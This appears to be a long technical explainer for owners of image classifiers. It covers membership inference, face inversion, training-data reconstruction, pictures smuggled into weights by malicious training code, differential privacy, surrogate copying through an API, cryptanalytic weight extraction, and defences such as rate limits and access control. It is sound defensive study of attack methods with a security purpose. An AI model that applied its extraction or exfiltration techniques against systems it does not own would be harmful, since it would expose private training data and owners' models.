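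The leading black-box attack, LiRA, corrects for this. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target, and includes the candidate picture in the training sets of only some of them. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, explain that LiRA converts the probability p of the correct label into the score

ln(p / (1 − p))

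and asks which group of shadow models the target's score fits better. Suppose the score for one picture averages 4.6 in models that trained on it (p = 0.99) and 2.2 in models that did not (p = 0.90), with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target's score is 4.6, that result is about 18 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The attack is expensive, since Jebreel and Sánchez assume an attacker who trains 256 shadow models.

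Membership inference requires the attacker to already have the candidate picture, so it doesn't reveal unknown pictures. It matters most when a picture's presence in the training set is itself sensitive, as with a clinic's scans.

### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the weights give a membership attacker nothing beyond the loss. They assumed that training produces a set of weights w with a probability proportional to

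exp(−total loss on the training pictures / T)

where T, the temperature, controls how random training is. Under this assumption, two sets of weights with the same total training loss are equally likely. Adding one picture to the training set can then change the probability of w only through that picture's own loss. The best possible attack computes

s = (τ − L) / T

where L is the target's loss on the picture and τ is roughly its typical loss in models that have never seen it. If the attacker gave the picture a probability λ of being a member beforehand, the new probability is

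σ(s + ln(λ / (1 − λ))), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

The full version averages this over the possible contents of the rest of the training set. For a picture with τ = 0.5, L = 0.1 and T = 0.2, s is 2. An attacker who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the picture was in the training set would raise that estimate to 45%. If L had equalled τ, the estimate would have stayed at 10%.

A customer who sees the probability p for the correct label can calculate the loss, L = −ln(p). If the customer can also estimate τ with shadow models, they can apply the formula without the weights, and a thief would do no better with it. But if the API returns only labels, a thief can use the stolen file to calculate the loss that the owner was withholding.

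*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) uses this argument to justify studying only black-box attacks.

### Where ordinary training breaks the assumption

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) replied in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the assumed distribution doesn't describe stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which updates the weights on small random batches of pictures. The distribution fits a method that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero, whereas ordinary training keeps its steps fairly large and stops after a limited number. Two sets of weights with the same loss are therefore not equally likely, because the probability also depends on the gradient and on how sharply the loss curves near each set.

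The Hessian is a square table that records that curvature by listing how fast the gradient for each weight changes as each weight changes. For a single weight, dividing the gradient by the curvature estimates how far a picture pulls the weight. A gradient of 0.2 gives a pull of 0.05 if the curvature is 4, and a pull of 2 if the curvature is 0.1. For a whole network, the attacker multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian.

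The inverse-Hessian attack combines the candidate's loss, how much the candidate would change the weights, and how closely the direction of that change matches the change from the other training pictures. Two further terms, which come from a penalty on large weights, made almost no difference. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the loss is bowl-shaped near the final weights and that removing one picture doesn't change that shape.

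The table shows the share of members each attack detected when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. Random guessing would detect 0.1% of members. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes that Suri and colleagues give.

| Training data | Parameters per model | LiRA | Inverse-Hessian attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | About 22,500 | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Clothing pictures | About 4,800 | 0.63% | 0.89% |
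| Handwritten digits, odd or even | About 800 | 0.63% | 0.51% |

The new attack's large gain is on shopping records. On pictures, it was slightly better in one test and slightly worse in the other. All three models are also smaller than the 62,006-parameter tutorial network.

Larger models are a problem because the Hessian's size grows with the square of the number of parameters. For the shopping model, calculating it took 43 minutes, and testing each record took another 0.16 seconds. That was faster than LiRA, which took 192 minutes to prepare. But for ResNet-18, with 11 million weights, the Hessian would have about 121 trillion entries and fill roughly 480 terabytes. An approximation avoids storing it but took 85 seconds per record even on the small shopping model, or almost a day for 1,000 records.

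The attack also needs every other record in the training set, as well as the learning rate and other training settings, which a stolen checkpoint may contain. On a smaller set of shopping records, it detected 19.09% of members when the attacker had all the other records, 4.17% with 90% of them, and 1.59% with 80%. LiRA detected 2.79% without any of them. These records don't explain the whole advantage, since a black-box attack that also had access to all of them did worse overall. But few thieves would have them, and Suri and colleagues present the method as a way for owners to audit their own models.

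Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, describe a white-box attack that a thief could more plausibly use. It needs the weights and a pool of candidate pictures that includes at least part of the training set. The theory behind it is that training leaves the weights close to a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training picture:

w ≈ c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + c₃g₃ + …

The attacker calculates the gradient g for each candidate picture, then solves for the coefficients c that make the weighted sum of the gradients equal the network's weights. Suppose a network has three weights, (2, 4, 2), and the candidates' gradients are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The only solution is 2, 4 and 0, so the first two pictures appear to be training pictures and the third does not. Training pictures that the network classifies very easily should also get coefficients near zero, so a low coefficient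 doesn't prove that a picture was absent from the training set.

Golbari and colleagues report that their attack beat both black-box and earlier white-box attacks on three datasets of small images. The attackers in that comparison didn't know the training settings, the source of the non-members or the share of members, which hurts LiRA in particular. The result therefore shows that the weights can make up for missing knowledge, but not that they help an attacker who can already build good shadow models.

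### One true match in three

Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false matches if members are rare. Suppose a thief has 1,000 candidate pictures, of which 10 were in the training set, and an attack that detects 5% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. On average, it flags

10 × 0.05 = 0.5 members and 990 × 0.001 = 0.99 non-members.

If 10 of the 1,000 candidates are members of the training set, about one match in three is correct. If 500 were members, as many studies assume, 98% of the matches would be correct. The inverse-Hessian attack detected 0.89% of members in a test on clothing pictures. At that rate, with 10 members, about one match in twelve would be correct.

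A real attacker would probably do worse, because it is hard to set the false-alarm rate precisely. Many researchers choose the threshold from the target's scores for pictures whose membership they already know. When Jebreel and Sánchez allowed the attacker to use only shadow models, the actual false-alarm rate differed from the intended one, and LiRA's matches often became much less reliable, especially when at most 10% of the candidates were members. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, only one match in seven would be correct.

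The pictures an attack flags also change from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez cite an earlier comparison of six leading attacks, in which two runs of the same attack typically agreed on fewer than 40% of the pictures that either had flagged. In their own tests, the ranking of pictures from most to least suspicious was more stable. An owner who wants to remove the most exposed pictures before retraining should combine several runs.

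A low base rate doesn't protect everyone. A hospital may have trained on most of its scans of a rare condition, and someone who already suspects that a particular patient was included starts with a probability well above 1%.

Common methods for preventing overfitting, such as varying the pictures during training and stopping early, made LiRA considerably weaker in these tests and improved the classifiers' accuracy. Starting from a model trained on other data helped further. To estimate exposure without running an attack, Jebreel and Sánchez suggest dividing the average loss on new pictures by the average loss on training pictures. A classifier with losses of 0.60 and 0.02 has a ratio of 30 and is probably much more exposed than one with losses of 0.50 and 0.40, whose ratio is 1.25.

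### Generating a face that the classifier recognises

Model inversion starts from a label, such as an employee's name, and looks for a picture to which the classifier gives that label with high confidence. Adjusting the pixels directly usually produces something closer to noise than to a face. Modern attacks therefore use an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic picture. The attacker trains it on public faces that don't include the target, then searches for the code z that minimizes

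−ln p(target | G(z)) + k × (penalty for unusual codes)

Here G(z) is the generated face, p is the classifier's probability for the target's name, and k sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the faces realistic. An attacker with the weights can calculate a gradient through the classifier and generator to find how to change the code. An attacker who sees only labels can try many nearby codes and move away from those that the classifier assigns to someone else.

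The hard part is deciding whether a generated face looks like the right person. Most studies run it through a second classifier, trained on the same private photos, and count a success if the output is the target's name. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that this often counts failures as successes. In its attack on a ResNet-18 trained on photos of 530 people, the second classifier gave the target's name to 89.04% of the generated faces that did not show the target. When the researchers paired ordinary photos of strangers with random names from among the 530, the classifier gave the paired name to only 0.94%.

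They conclude that many generated faces work like adversarial examples, with features that lead both classifiers to identify the target but mean nothing to a person. The comparison probably overstates how much of the error this explains. The attack had optimized the generated faces so that the first classifier would identify them as the target, while the strangers' photos were random. Photos of strangers who resembled the target would have been a fairer test. Either way, agreement between two classifiers trained on the same photos is weak evidence that a generated face resembles the target.

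Ho and colleagues then used Google's Gemini 2.0 model to judge the results of 27 attack set-ups against real photos. For the ResNet-18 attack, the success rate fell from 91.39% to 28.37%. No set-up reached 80%, although the standard method had scored several above 90%.

Gemini also makes mistakes. In a check against human judges, it accepted between 15% and 23% of the pictures that people had rejected (the paper gives both figures), while the standard method accepted 43.70%. The 43.70% figure is far below 89%, but it covers a mixture of attacks and leaves out pictures on which the judges disagreed. The standard scores are clearly inflated, but the size of the error depends on the attack and the judge.

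The new scores allow a rough comparison of white-box and label-only attacks. All the attacks in the table targeted the same type of classifier, a VGG16 trained on photos of 1,000 celebrities.

| Attack | Access | Standard score | Score with Gemini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMMA | Weights | 90.13% | 79.93% |
| PLGMI | Weights | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| KEDMI | Weights | 73.13% | 69.53% |
| BREP-MI | Labels only | 80.94% | 72.91% |

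The label-only attack came within about seven percentage points of the best white-box attack and beat the weakest. An attacker with the weights would still avoid having to send queries, which the owner might notice. But keeping the weights secret would do little to prevent inversion if anyone could query the service freely.

The choice of generator made a bigger difference. The white-box attacks in the table used a generator trained on other celebrities from the same photo collection. When the generator was trained on ordinary faces from Flickr instead, PLGMI's score, as judged by Gemini, fell from 73.73% to 48.47%. Another attack, on the ResNet-18, scored 34.46% with a generator trained on Flickr faces and 1.56% with one trained on portraits from art. A classifier is probably harder to attack if its training photos are unlike anything public, such as infrared pictures from a factory gate,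 and an attempt to invert Android's SafetyCore classifier failed.

Even a successful inversion usually produces a likeness of the person rather than a copy of a training photo. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) ran three inversion attacks on classifiers of handwritten digits. The reconstructed images received the intended label up to 95% of the time, but their structural similarity to the originals averaged about 0.5, where 1 means identical. The attacks recovered the general shape of a digit but not the details of each example.

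Inversion is therefore a privacy problem mainly when each label stands for a person. If the label is "cracked weld", the attacker gets a picture of a typical cracked weld. The owner of a face classifier can reduce the risk by changing how labels are scored during training. In one of Ho and colleagues' tests, this cut the attack's success rate from 28.68% to 10.54%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.86% to 92.21%.

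### Rebuilding a picture from ten examples

Reconstruction aims to recover an actual picture from the training set. Golbari and colleagues note that earlier attacks recovered dozens of pictures almost perfectly, but only from simple networks trained on at most a few thousand images. Other attacks required the attacker to know every training picture except one.

In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) drop that requirement. They attack fine-tuned classifiers in which the owner trained only one or two new final layers. Each training set contained 10 to 40 pictures in total.

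The attacker first trains 2.56 million small shadow classifiers on other pictures of the same kind. The attacker then uses these examples of which weights result from which pictures to train another network, the reconstructor, which takes a classifier's weights as input and produces one of its training pictures. This training took up to 72 hours on one graphics card. Finally, the attacker feeds the stolen weights to the reconstructor.

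Besides the weights, the attacker has to know the architecture, the training method and its settings, the size of the training set and the kind of pictures in it, but not the random starting weights. Some of this knowledge can be approximate. A reconstructor trained on different kinds of objects still succeeded 17.1% of the time, although it also produced a chance match 4.4% of the time.

Chance matches matter here because a success means only that the output is about as close to a training picture as that picture's nearest neighbour in a large collection. Suppose an attacker ignores the weights and always submits the same average-looking face, which is close enough to 2% of all faces. With 40 pictures in the training set, the chance that it matches at least one is

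1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%.

Maciazek and Allison therefore also report how often the attack succeeds when they set the threshold so that only 1% of outputs match an unrelated training set.

| Pictures | Success with 10 training pictures | Success with 40 training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| Small photos of objects and animals | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| Faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

The steep drop makes sense because with 10 pictures, each digit or object class had only one, which largely determined the new weights for that class. With 40, each class had four, and their effects blended. The evidence gives little reason to expect this attack to work on a class with hundreds of pictures. The attack is a bigger concern for a network adapted with a handful of photos, such as a door camera trained to recognise one resident.

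### Pictures planted by the training code

Kim and colleagues describe a much more serious leak, but it requires a malicious change to the training code. A developer downloads what looks like a convenient training tool. Before training begins, the tool writes private pictures into selected weights, then keeps those weights fixed while training adjusts the others to compensate. Anyone who later gets the file and knows which weights hold the pictures can extract them.

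With the default settings, the file held about 146 pictures, and reading them took less than half a second. The copies were almost identical to the originals, and the classifier's accuracy barely changed. The planted pictures remained recognisable after the researchers converted the weights to 8-bit integers. Removing 30% of the weights removed some of the pictures' colour, and further training made them noisier.

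Kim and colleagues' results show that a weight file can carry data out of a secure site. A hospital might forbid anyone to export scans but allow a contractor to take the finished classifier, and the contractor could then carry scans out in the weights without stealing the file. The results don't show how much a normally trained network remembers, since ordinary training doesn't store pictures this way.

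The researchers gave the tool to 30 final-year software students with limited knowledge of deep learning, and only one found the malicious code. Experienced engineers might do better. Checking the finished weights is unlikely to be enough, because the overall statistics of the tampered models' weights looked much like those of clean models. The owner should review outside training code before running it on private pictures. Comparing an early checkpoint with the final file might also help, since planted weights should stay the same while most others change, though deliberately frozen layers would also stay the same.

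### What differential privacy guarantees, and what it costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one picture can affect the weights. In the form that Sablayrolles and colleagues use, training is ε-differentially private if, for every possible picture and every possible rest of the training set,

ln [ P(w with the picture) / P(w without it) ] < ε

where P is the probability that training produces the weights w. With ε = 0.1, including the picture can make any particular result at most 1.11 times as likely. The guarantee holds even if the attacker has the weight file and knows every other training picture. It also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

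Under this definition, access to the weights can multiply the odds that a picture was a member by at most eᵋ. If each of the earlier thief's candidates has a 1% chance of being a member, then with ε = 1 the thief can't become more than 2.7% sure of any of them. With ε = 8, the limit is 97%, so the guarantee gives little protection. Real attacks may achieve much less than the limit, but an owner who counts on that is relying on test results, since the guarantee doesn't ensure it.

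The usual method, DP-SGD, changes each training step. It calculates a separate gradient for each picture, shrinks any gradient longer than a set length, sums them and adds random noise. Most practical versions give a slightly weaker guarantee, in which a second number, δ, allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.

The noise lowers accuracy, especially with little data. If the noise added to the summed gradients stays the same, its effect on the average gradient is 1,000 times as large with 10 pictures as with 10,000. Maciazek and Allison measured how much noise they needed to keep their reconstruction attack's success rate at or below 1.5% when the rate of chance matches was 1%. That much noise lowered the classifiers' accuracy by more than 30 percentage points with 10 training pictures and by slightly more than 10 points with 40 pictures.

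Even that noise gave only a weak formal guarantee. For the object photos, ε was 15.5 with 10 pictures and 41.8 with 40, and e¹⁵·⁵ is more than five million. The noise stopped this attack, but an attacker with more knowledge might still succeed.

These losses don't apply to a classifier trained on 100,000 pictures. Maciazek and Allison write that, with enough data, differential privacy can stop even an attacker who knows all but one picture, with little or no loss of accuracy. But Jebreel and Sánchez regard only values of ε up to 1 as meaningful, and say that the loss of accuracy and the extra computing have limited the use of differential privacy. The two views are compatible, because blocking reconstruction takes less noise than hiding whether a picture was in the training set. An owner should decide which protection the pictures need, then train a trial version and measure its accuracy.

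The standard guarantee of differential privacy covers single pictures, which is a serious limit for face classifiers. If the training set contains 20 photos of the same person, the bound for that person is 20 times ε. Differential privacy also doesn't hide what a whole class has in common, so it isn't guaranteed to prevent inversion of a face that the classifier learned from many photos. The noise has to be added during training, so the owner can't protect an already leaked file this way.

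## Comparing the stolen file with a copy made through the API

A rival may not need to steal the classifier, because anyone with an account can send pictures to the service, keep the answers and train a copy on them. If that copy is nearly as good as the original, guarding the weight file protects less than the owner may think. Whether it is good enough depends on the rival's purpose, since a copy can match the original's accuracy and still behave differently.

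### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

Suppose two classifiers label the same 100 pictures. One gets pictures 1 to 10 wrong and the other gets pictures 11 to 20 wrong. Both are 90% accurate, yet they agree on only 80 pictures. If their mistakes fell at random, the result would be similar. Both would be right on about 81 pictures, and they would make the same mistake on at most about one more.

Fidelity measures this agreement. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, split it into two parts:

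fidelity = share both label correctly + share both get wrong in the same way

A functionally equivalent copy matches the original much more closely. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a copy that gives the same raw output as the original for every possible input. The raw outputs are the class scores before the program turns them into probabilities. An attacker who sees only labels can't make a copy this exact, because doubling every score leaves all the labels unchanged.

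An equivalent copy may still contain different parameters from the original. A neuron is one of a layer's weighted sums, together with the step that sets negative results to zero. Doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron, and halving the weights that carry its result onward, changes the file but not the output. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, has the same effect. An attacker can't distinguish these versions by querying the API, so only theft is sure to yield the owner's exact parameters. An equivalent copy is just as useful as the stolen file for running the classifier or calculating image gradients.

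### Training a surrogate on the owner's answers

The usual way to copy a classifier is to train a surrogate model. The attacker collects pictures, sends them to the API and stores each picture with the answer. The attacker then trains a network to minimize

L = −ln q(answer)

where q is the probability that the surrogate gives to the label the API returned. This is the ordinary training loss, with the owner's answer in place of the true label. If the API returns a probability pₖ for every class k, the attacker can use all of them:

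L = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

If the target rates a picture as 55% cat and 40% dog, a surrogate trained on those scores learns that the picture lies near the border between the two classes, which it would not learn from the label "cat" alone.

Since queries cost money, some attackers choose them in rounds, a method called active learning. They train a first surrogate on a small random set, use it to pick the pictures most likely to improve it, query the target with those and train again. *Knockoff Nets* (2019), an early and much-cited attack, used reinforcement learning to choose among photos unrelated to the target's task. There are now many variants, and Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers.

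To check the surrogate, the attacker keeps some of the pictures labelled by the API out of training and counts how often the surrogate gives them the same label. This check can mislead an attacker whose pictures differ from those the classifier normally receives. In one test by Oliynyk and colleagues, a surrogate trained on computer-generated pictures agreed with the target on 93% of the held-back pictures but only 77% of real photos. Another surrogate, trained on photos harder than the target's own, scored 78% on the attacker's check and 90% on the real test.

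### What determines the quality of the copy

The same study trained three target classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked each in 180 ways. In every attack, the attacker saw only labels. The table shows the fidelity of ResNet-18 surrogates to a ResNet-34 target that was 93.61% accurate.

| Pictures sent to the target | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own training pictures | 82.50% | 91.01% | 93.40% |
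| Other pictures of the same ten classes | 71.49% | 84.69% | 89.64% |
| Pictures from an image generator | 66.32% | 73.40% | 77.28% |

The kind of picture mattered about as much as the number. The surrogate did better with 10,000 pictures from another collection than with 45,000 generated ones. Few outsiders have the owner's training pictures, so the second row is the most realistic case for a classifier of everyday things. If the classifier sorts X-ray images of welds, an outsider may struggle to get even 1,000 suitable pictures.

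Active learning helped most with generated pictures and a medium query budget. At 10,000 queries it raised fidelity from 73.40% to 78.55%, but at 1,000 and 5,000 the results were mixed. Earlier attacks with generated pictures typically used millions of queries, and one needed 8 million to reach 87.93% accuracy from labels alone.

Architecture mattered less, as long as the surrogate was large enough. With 45,000 of the target's training pictures, a ResNet-34 surrogate reached a fidelity of 93.50%, and SimpleNet, which has about a quarter as many parameters, reached 91.41%. At 1,000 queries SimpleNet reached only 51%, but unlike the ResNets it had not started from weights trained on ImageNet, which probably explains most of the gap. An owner therefore gains little by hiding the architecture from someone who trains a surrogate.

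Oliynyk and colleagues didn't test attackers who see probabilities, but every study in their review that compared probabilities with labels found probabilities more useful. In one study, an attacker sent 100,000 unrelated photos to a target with 94.6% accuracy. The surrogate was 88.2% accurate when it learned from probabilities and 53.6% when it learned from labels. Suitable pictures can make up for much of this loss. In the second row of the table, the surrogate trained on 45,000 labels was 89.4% accurate.

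The surrogates copied the target's correct answers much better than its mistakes. A ResNet-34 surrogate with the same architecture and training pictures as the target reproduced 98.4% of the correct answers but only 21.1% of the mistakes. The researchers conclude that the target's accuracy limits the fidelity of a copy. This is a strong tendency rather than a strict limit, since one of their surrogates reached 91.95% fidelity to a target with 91.76% accuracy.

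That surrogate was also 96.29% accurate, so the copy was more accurate than the original. It would suit a rival who wants to sell a classifier. But someone who wants to know which cracked parts the owner's system lets through needs a model that makes the same mistakes as the original. The weight file reproduces all of those mistakes, while a surrogate loses many of them.

These results come from ten everyday classes that anyone can label. A surrogate trained on true labels might have done as well, so the study doesn't show how much the API's answers contributed. Those answers would be worth more for a classifier whose labels come from doctors or experienced inspectors.

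### How a neuron reveals its weights

A second kind of copying calculates the weights instead of imitating the answers. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2016 for logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns one weighted sum into a probability p. Since

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

every query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias b. For a picture with 3,072 colour values, 3,073 well-chosen queries are enough.

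A deep network combines many weighted sums, but the same idea works in small regions of the input space. Most of these attacks target networks that use ReLU, the step that turns negative results into zero. As long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value, the whole network behaves like a single weighted sum. Where a neuron switches, the slope of the output changes abruptly, and the attacker can look for these points.

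Take a network with two inputs and one neuron, whose score is

s = 4 × max(0, 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 6) + 1.

With x₂ at 0, the score stays at 1 until x₁ reaches 3, then rises by 8 per unit. With x₁ at 0, it stays at 1 until x₂ reaches 2, then rises by 12 per unit. The slopes give a weight ratio of 2 to 3, and the switching point at x₁ = 3 gives a bias of −3 times the first weight. The attacker can't tell whether the neuron has weights 2 and 3 followed by a factor of 4, or weights 4 and 6 followed by a factor of 2, but both networks give the same score for every input.

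In a larger network, other neurons also contribute to the slope. If the slope changes from 5 to 13, a neuron may have switched on and added 8, or switched off and stopped subtracting 8. The attacker has to work out which happened, a step called sign recovery. After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the next layer and repeat the process. Researchers call this method cryptanalytic extraction because it resembles recovering a cipher's secret key from chosen messages.

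An attacker who sees only labels can't measure slopes, but can find the boundary where the label changes. The boundary is flat wherever no neuron switches, and it usually bends where one does. In the example, the neuron switches along the line 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 6. If the attacker finds two bends caused by this neuron, at (3, 0) and (0, 2), the line through them gives the ratios between the neuron's weights and bias. For a real picture, the attacker must also measure the boundary's tilt on each side of a bend, which takes many queries per pixel.

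### The million-parameter result and the objection to it

The first label-only attack, by Chen and colleagues, needed computing time that grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and they demonstrated it on networks with at most four hidden neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes a much faster method and reports recovering all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden neurons. On a 256-core machine, recovering the weights without their signs took about 16 hours, and recovering the signs took about 8.5.

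Those times exclude some of the hardest work. To speed up the test, the researchers calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's parameters instead of measuring it with queries. They also assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly. They skipped grouping about a million bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks with a simple method, and checked afterwards that the grouping worked in principle. The experiment supports the separate parts of the method, but it doesn't show that an outsider extracted a million parameters through an API.

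"Polynomial" means that the number of queries and the computing time grow no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argue that extraction isn't always polynomial. A neuron that is always on never causes a bend, so the attacker can't recover its weights directly. The attacker can't ignore it either, because its output affects every later layer. In trained networks with 20 layers, the researchers found neurons whose chance of switching fell exponentially with depth. If a neuron is off for only one random input in a billion, an attacker needs about a billion inputs to see it off once. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose inferring such a neuron's contribution from bends caused by neurons in the next layer.

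### The attacks of September 2026

In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same three researchers then carried out the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks without looking inside them. They attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits or clothing, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Their method determines a neuron's sign by comparing the boundary's tilt on the two sides of a bend, because the neuron's weights influence the tilt only on the side where the neuron is on.

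The attack recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. It took about 5.3 billion queries for each network with four hidden layers and 106 billion for each with six, or roughly 265,000 queries per bend. Judging by their layer sizes, these networks have only about 14,000 parameters each. The copies gave the same label as the originals for 98.5% to 100% of random-noise test inputs. Agreement on real pictures of digits could be lower if the missing neurons respond to them more often than to noise.

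*Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for sign recovery. The researchers recovered all 512 signs of a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers, while the earlier method could require up to 2⁵² guesses to resolve the signs it left uncertain. But they assumed the attacker already had the earlier layers and the unsigned weights, and only estimated the number of queries for this network.

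Other attacks don't require knowing the architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess how many neurons a layer has and test the guess on the next layer. If the guess is three too high, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. With access to raw outputs, they recovered a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in 44 minutes, using about 8 million queries. A second version of the method took two and a half hours and about 14 million queries.

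*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for convolutional networks, the type most often used for pictures. A filter sees only a small patch of the picture at a time, so the weights recovered for one of its positions are zero outside that patch. A 5-by-5 block of non-zero weights reveals a 5-by-5 filter, and the distance between blocks shows how far the filter moves at each step. The method worked with either raw outputs or labels. Extracting one small network from raw outputs took about 1.5 million queries. The networks that the researchers extracted completely had two convolution layers, like the PyTorch tutorial network. They also recovered the architecture of a network with three.

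### Why deployed classifiers are harder to extract

ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, about 800 times as many as the networks in the complete label-only attack. It also has shortcuts between layers, which none of these targets had. The million-parameter network was closer in size, but few companies would deploy it because it was only 52% accurate and had no convolution layers.

The attacks also assume unusually good access. Ito and colleagues let the attacker submit any list of numbers, including negative ones, to a network that calculates with high precision. An ordinary API accepts picture files with 256 levels per colour value and then resizes them, so the attacker can't adjust an input by a millionth of a level to find exactly where the label changes. Quantization should make extraction harder still, because rounded scores move in small steps and can hide the changes in slope.

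Extraction may still become practical. Within two years, label-only attacks progressed from extracting networks with four hidden neurons to networks with about a hundred. The risk is already worth taking seriously for a very small network that accepts high-precision sensor values and returns raw outputs.

### Theft and copying side by side

The table uses an invented fee of $1 per 1,000 pictures. The surrogate figures come from the ResNet-18 tests, and the extraction figures come from the complete label-only attack.

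| | Stolen weight file | Surrogate | Cryptanalytic extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | None | 1,000 to 45,000 | 5.3 to 106 billion |
| Fees | None | $1 to $45 | $5.3 million to $106 million |
| What the owner might notice | A record that somebody read the file, or nothing | Thousands of pictures that resemble a customer's | Billions of inputs that are mostly noise |
| Fidelity | 100% | 66% to 93% | 98.5% to 100% on random noise |
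| Image gradients | Exact | Approximate | Nearly exact where the recovery succeeds |

To build a surrogate, an attacker needs pictures and computing time as well as money for API fees. Stealing the file may take almost no effort if it sits unprotected in a phone app, and theft is then both easier and more useful than copying. If the file never leaves a well-guarded server, stealing it may be very difficult, and a rival who only wants a working classifier would probably start with the API.

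A surrogate's gradients are its weakest point. When Oliynyk and colleagues made adversarial examples on their surrogates, only 0% to 16% also fooled the target. Their method looked for the smallest change that would fool the surrogate, so the examples barely crossed its decision boundary. Larger changes would probably work more often, as they did in the transfer attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

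An owner can measure how good a copy made through the API would be by making one. The owner sends 10,000 pictures that an outsider could obtain to the company's own API, trains a surrogate on the answers, and measures its accuracy and fidelity on real customer pictures. Training a second surrogate on the same pictures with cheap human labels shows how much the API's answers add. If the first surrogate is almost as accurate as the original, protecting the weight file won't do much to stop rivals from building a comparable classifier. It would still keep attackers from getting the exact gradients and the classifier's particular mistakes.

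### Rate limits, reduced outputs and monitoring

A rate limit caps how many pictures an account may submit. At 1,000 a day, the 45,000 queries for a surrogate take 45 days with one account, or nine days with five. The 5.3 billion queries for cryptanalytic extraction would take one account more than 14,000 years. Rate limits are therefore a strong defence against cryptanalytic extraction but a weak one against surrogates. They also can't be lower than customers' normal use. A factory that checks 10,000 parts a day collects 45,000 answers within five days without sending any extra queries.

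The owner can also return less information. Chen and colleagues list five levels of output, from least to most detailed: the label alone, the probabilities of one, several or all classes, and the raw outputs. Withholding the raw outputs rules out the cheapest extraction attacks and affects few customers. Withholding probabilities hinders an attacker with unsuitable pictures much more than one with good pictures. It also hurts honest customers who set their own thresholds or send doubtful cases to a person.

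Some defences deliberately change a few answers. Oliynyk and colleagues tested two that altered about 1% of the labels. In most cases the surrogate's performance fell by no more than one percentage point, which makes sense because 99% of its training examples were unchanged. For the factory, altering 1% of the answers could mean up to 100 more mistakes a day, which is too many for so little protection.

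Monitoring for suspicious queries should work well against cryptanalytic extraction, which uses noise and long series of almost identical inputs. It may also catch someone who sends holiday photos to a classifier built to inspect welds. But Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a monitor shouldn't flag pictures of the kind the classifier is meant for, because honest customers send the same kind and would suffer from false alarms. They didn't test a monitor, so their argument rests on how similar an attacker's pictures are to those customers' pictures.

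An attacker can also spread the queries over several accounts so that each one looks like a small customer. The owner can respond by linking accounts that share payment details or send overlapping sets of pictures. Finding these overlaps requires records of past queries, and keeping customers' pictures creates a privacy risk. Storing fingerprints instead of the pictures reduces this risk, although a simple file hash misses a picture that the attacker has resized. The owner can't do any of this monitoring if the classifier runs offline on the customer's device.

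## Choosing protections for the weight file

If a stolen weight file would be worth clearly more than a copy made through the API, the owner has a reason to pay for protecting the file. The options below range from limiting who can access the file to trying to make a stolen copy useless. Access limits are usually cheaper and easier to check, so they should come first.

### Keep the file on a server and limit its readers

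Keeping the classifier on a server prevents theft from users' devices, although a customer can still train a surrogate on its answers. The classifier then needs a network connection, and the owner pays for the computing. If classifying one picture takes 0.1 seconds, 100,000 pictures a day take one machine less than three hours. But a thousand cameras that each send 30 pictures a second would need 3,000 machines, so continuous video usually has to be classified on the device.

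Engineers inside the company should be able to use the classifier without being able to copy it. They can send pictures to an internal service whose account is the only one with permanent permission to read the release file. An engineer who needs the file itself asks for temporary access, and a second person approves it. The log then records who read the file each time and why. A different account should have permission to replace the file, so that a thief who can read it can't also tamper with it.

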